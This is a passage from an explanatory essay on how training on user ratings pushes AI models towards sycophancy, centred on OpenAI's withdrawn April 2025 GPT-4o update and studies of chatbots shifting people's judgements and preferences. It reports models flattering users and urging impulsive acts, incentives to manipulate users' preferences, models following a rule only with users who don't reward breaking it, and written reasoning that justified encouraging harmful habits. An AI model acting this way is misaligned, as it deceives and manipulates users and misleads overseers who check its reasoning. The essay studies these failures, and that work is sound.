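Less than six months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that it had trained partly on ratings from real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

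OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes worsens sycophancy.

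A calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a sycophantic reply scores 2 points higher than an honest one on user ratings and 3 points lower on everything else. If ratings have weight w and everything else has weight 1 − w, training favours the sycophantic reply when 2w > 3(1 − w), or w > 0.6. Below 0.6, users' taste for agreement does no visible harm. Several changes that each raise w a little may look fine on their own but together push it above 0.6, which fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

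The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

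OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people come to regret. It would also move training from something like myopic reward towards real-time or final reward over a longer horizon, and those objectives create incentives to influence people.

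The episode is strong evidence that ratings from real users can push a widely used model towards telling people what they want to hear. It provides no evidence that the model changed what they wanted, because OpenAI published no measurements of users' preferences before and after, and people who already enjoyed agreement would have given the same ratings.

### Whether conversations change the people who score them

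Training rewards a system for changing people's preferences only if the system can change them and the change improves the feedback it receives. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured parts of this in real people.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, come closest to measuring both together. They first compared replies from 11 language models with human advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster, on average, in 51 per cent of 2,000 online forum posts where the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

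They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined themselves in it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Each person received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. The ratings below use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with non-sycophantic ones | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
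|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would therefore have rewarded the replies that left people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise.

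This goes beyond flattery, since people left with different views of their own conduct and different intentions. But the experiments compared two groups only after they had read the replies, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments also recorded everything straight away, so they would have missed anyone who later apologised and thought less of the advice. The best evidence on how ratings change with hindsight is still the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, which measured regret over a purchase rather than a change in values.

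How long such changes last affects what a rating means. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved people's reported values towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than a non-interactive AI condition did. The shift faded quickly, but people often use such systems while making a decision, and the values active at that moment are especially likely to shape the choice. Those values may also shape a rating given at the end of the conversation, so a developer who asked again the next day could get an answer based on different priorities.

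*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which waiting would not have undone a chatbot's influence. Fifty-three people used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. For four of the cases, they then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and for four others with a chatbot that discussed other things. Forty-seven of them returned about two weeks later.

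| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time, so some of the change may not be due to persuasion. The neutral cases are a weak check on this drift because they started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out, but the sample is small, and the effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were inconsistent. The term "moral values"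 in the title is also too broad for a study of ratings of particular cases. Most importantly, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The experiment therefore bears on what a system could do to people's judgements, but it doesn't show whether training on feedback would lead a system to do so.

A commercial system would gain most from a stronger preference for the system itself. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had asked for a person. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-4o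 and repeated it with Claude Opus 4.6.

In a study conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences for whom to discuss personal matters with shifted from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations had become personal.

This counts as preference change here, rather than a liking for flattery, because it concerns what people would choose afterwards. Some of it may be ordinary learning, since someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it helpful has a good reason to use it again. The shift away from people is harder to explain as learning, because a conversation with a chatbot gives no new evidence about one's friends. Whatever the cause, a developer who rewarded a model for bringing users back would be rewarding this change. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether any developer's training had produced this change.

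### Published rules as part of the reward

Developers train for more than user approval. In its second account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI says that the qualities it considers when designing reward signals include whether users like the replies and whether the replies follow the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI also says that the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

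A rule like this doesn't become easier to satisfy when a user's preferences change. If the Model Spec discourages flattery, it does so whether the user is subdued or cheerful. The rule is therefore closest to privileged reward, with the company's standard as the authority. It also resembles the standards for social roles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, except that they want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate those standards. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour, which would be a step towards such negotiation.

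The company's other remedies seem to serve different objectives. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction serves users' later preferences. Custom instructions let users state in advance how they want ChatGPT to behave, which is close to initial reward until they change the instructions. OpenAI also planned to let people steer the chatbot with feedback during a conversation, which serves their preferences at the time. These remedies could lead to different dinners for Alice, and OpenAI does not explain in either of its accounts of the update which of her wishes should prevail.

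Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a trained model will follow it. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but the update was sycophantic anyway. OpenAI wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough" without strong tests. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues found excessive agreement in models from several companies, so the problem was not confined to one release. Those models are now old, so the results don't show how current ones behave.

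Adherence to a rule is hard to test because a model can break the rule only with users who reward it for doing so, and follow it with everyone else. Williams and colleagues also had their chatbots write out their reasoning before replying. When the chatbots encouraged users' harmful habits, the written reasoning almost always justified this as good for the users' well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who checked it for concern about users' long-term interests would have found that concern expressed often.
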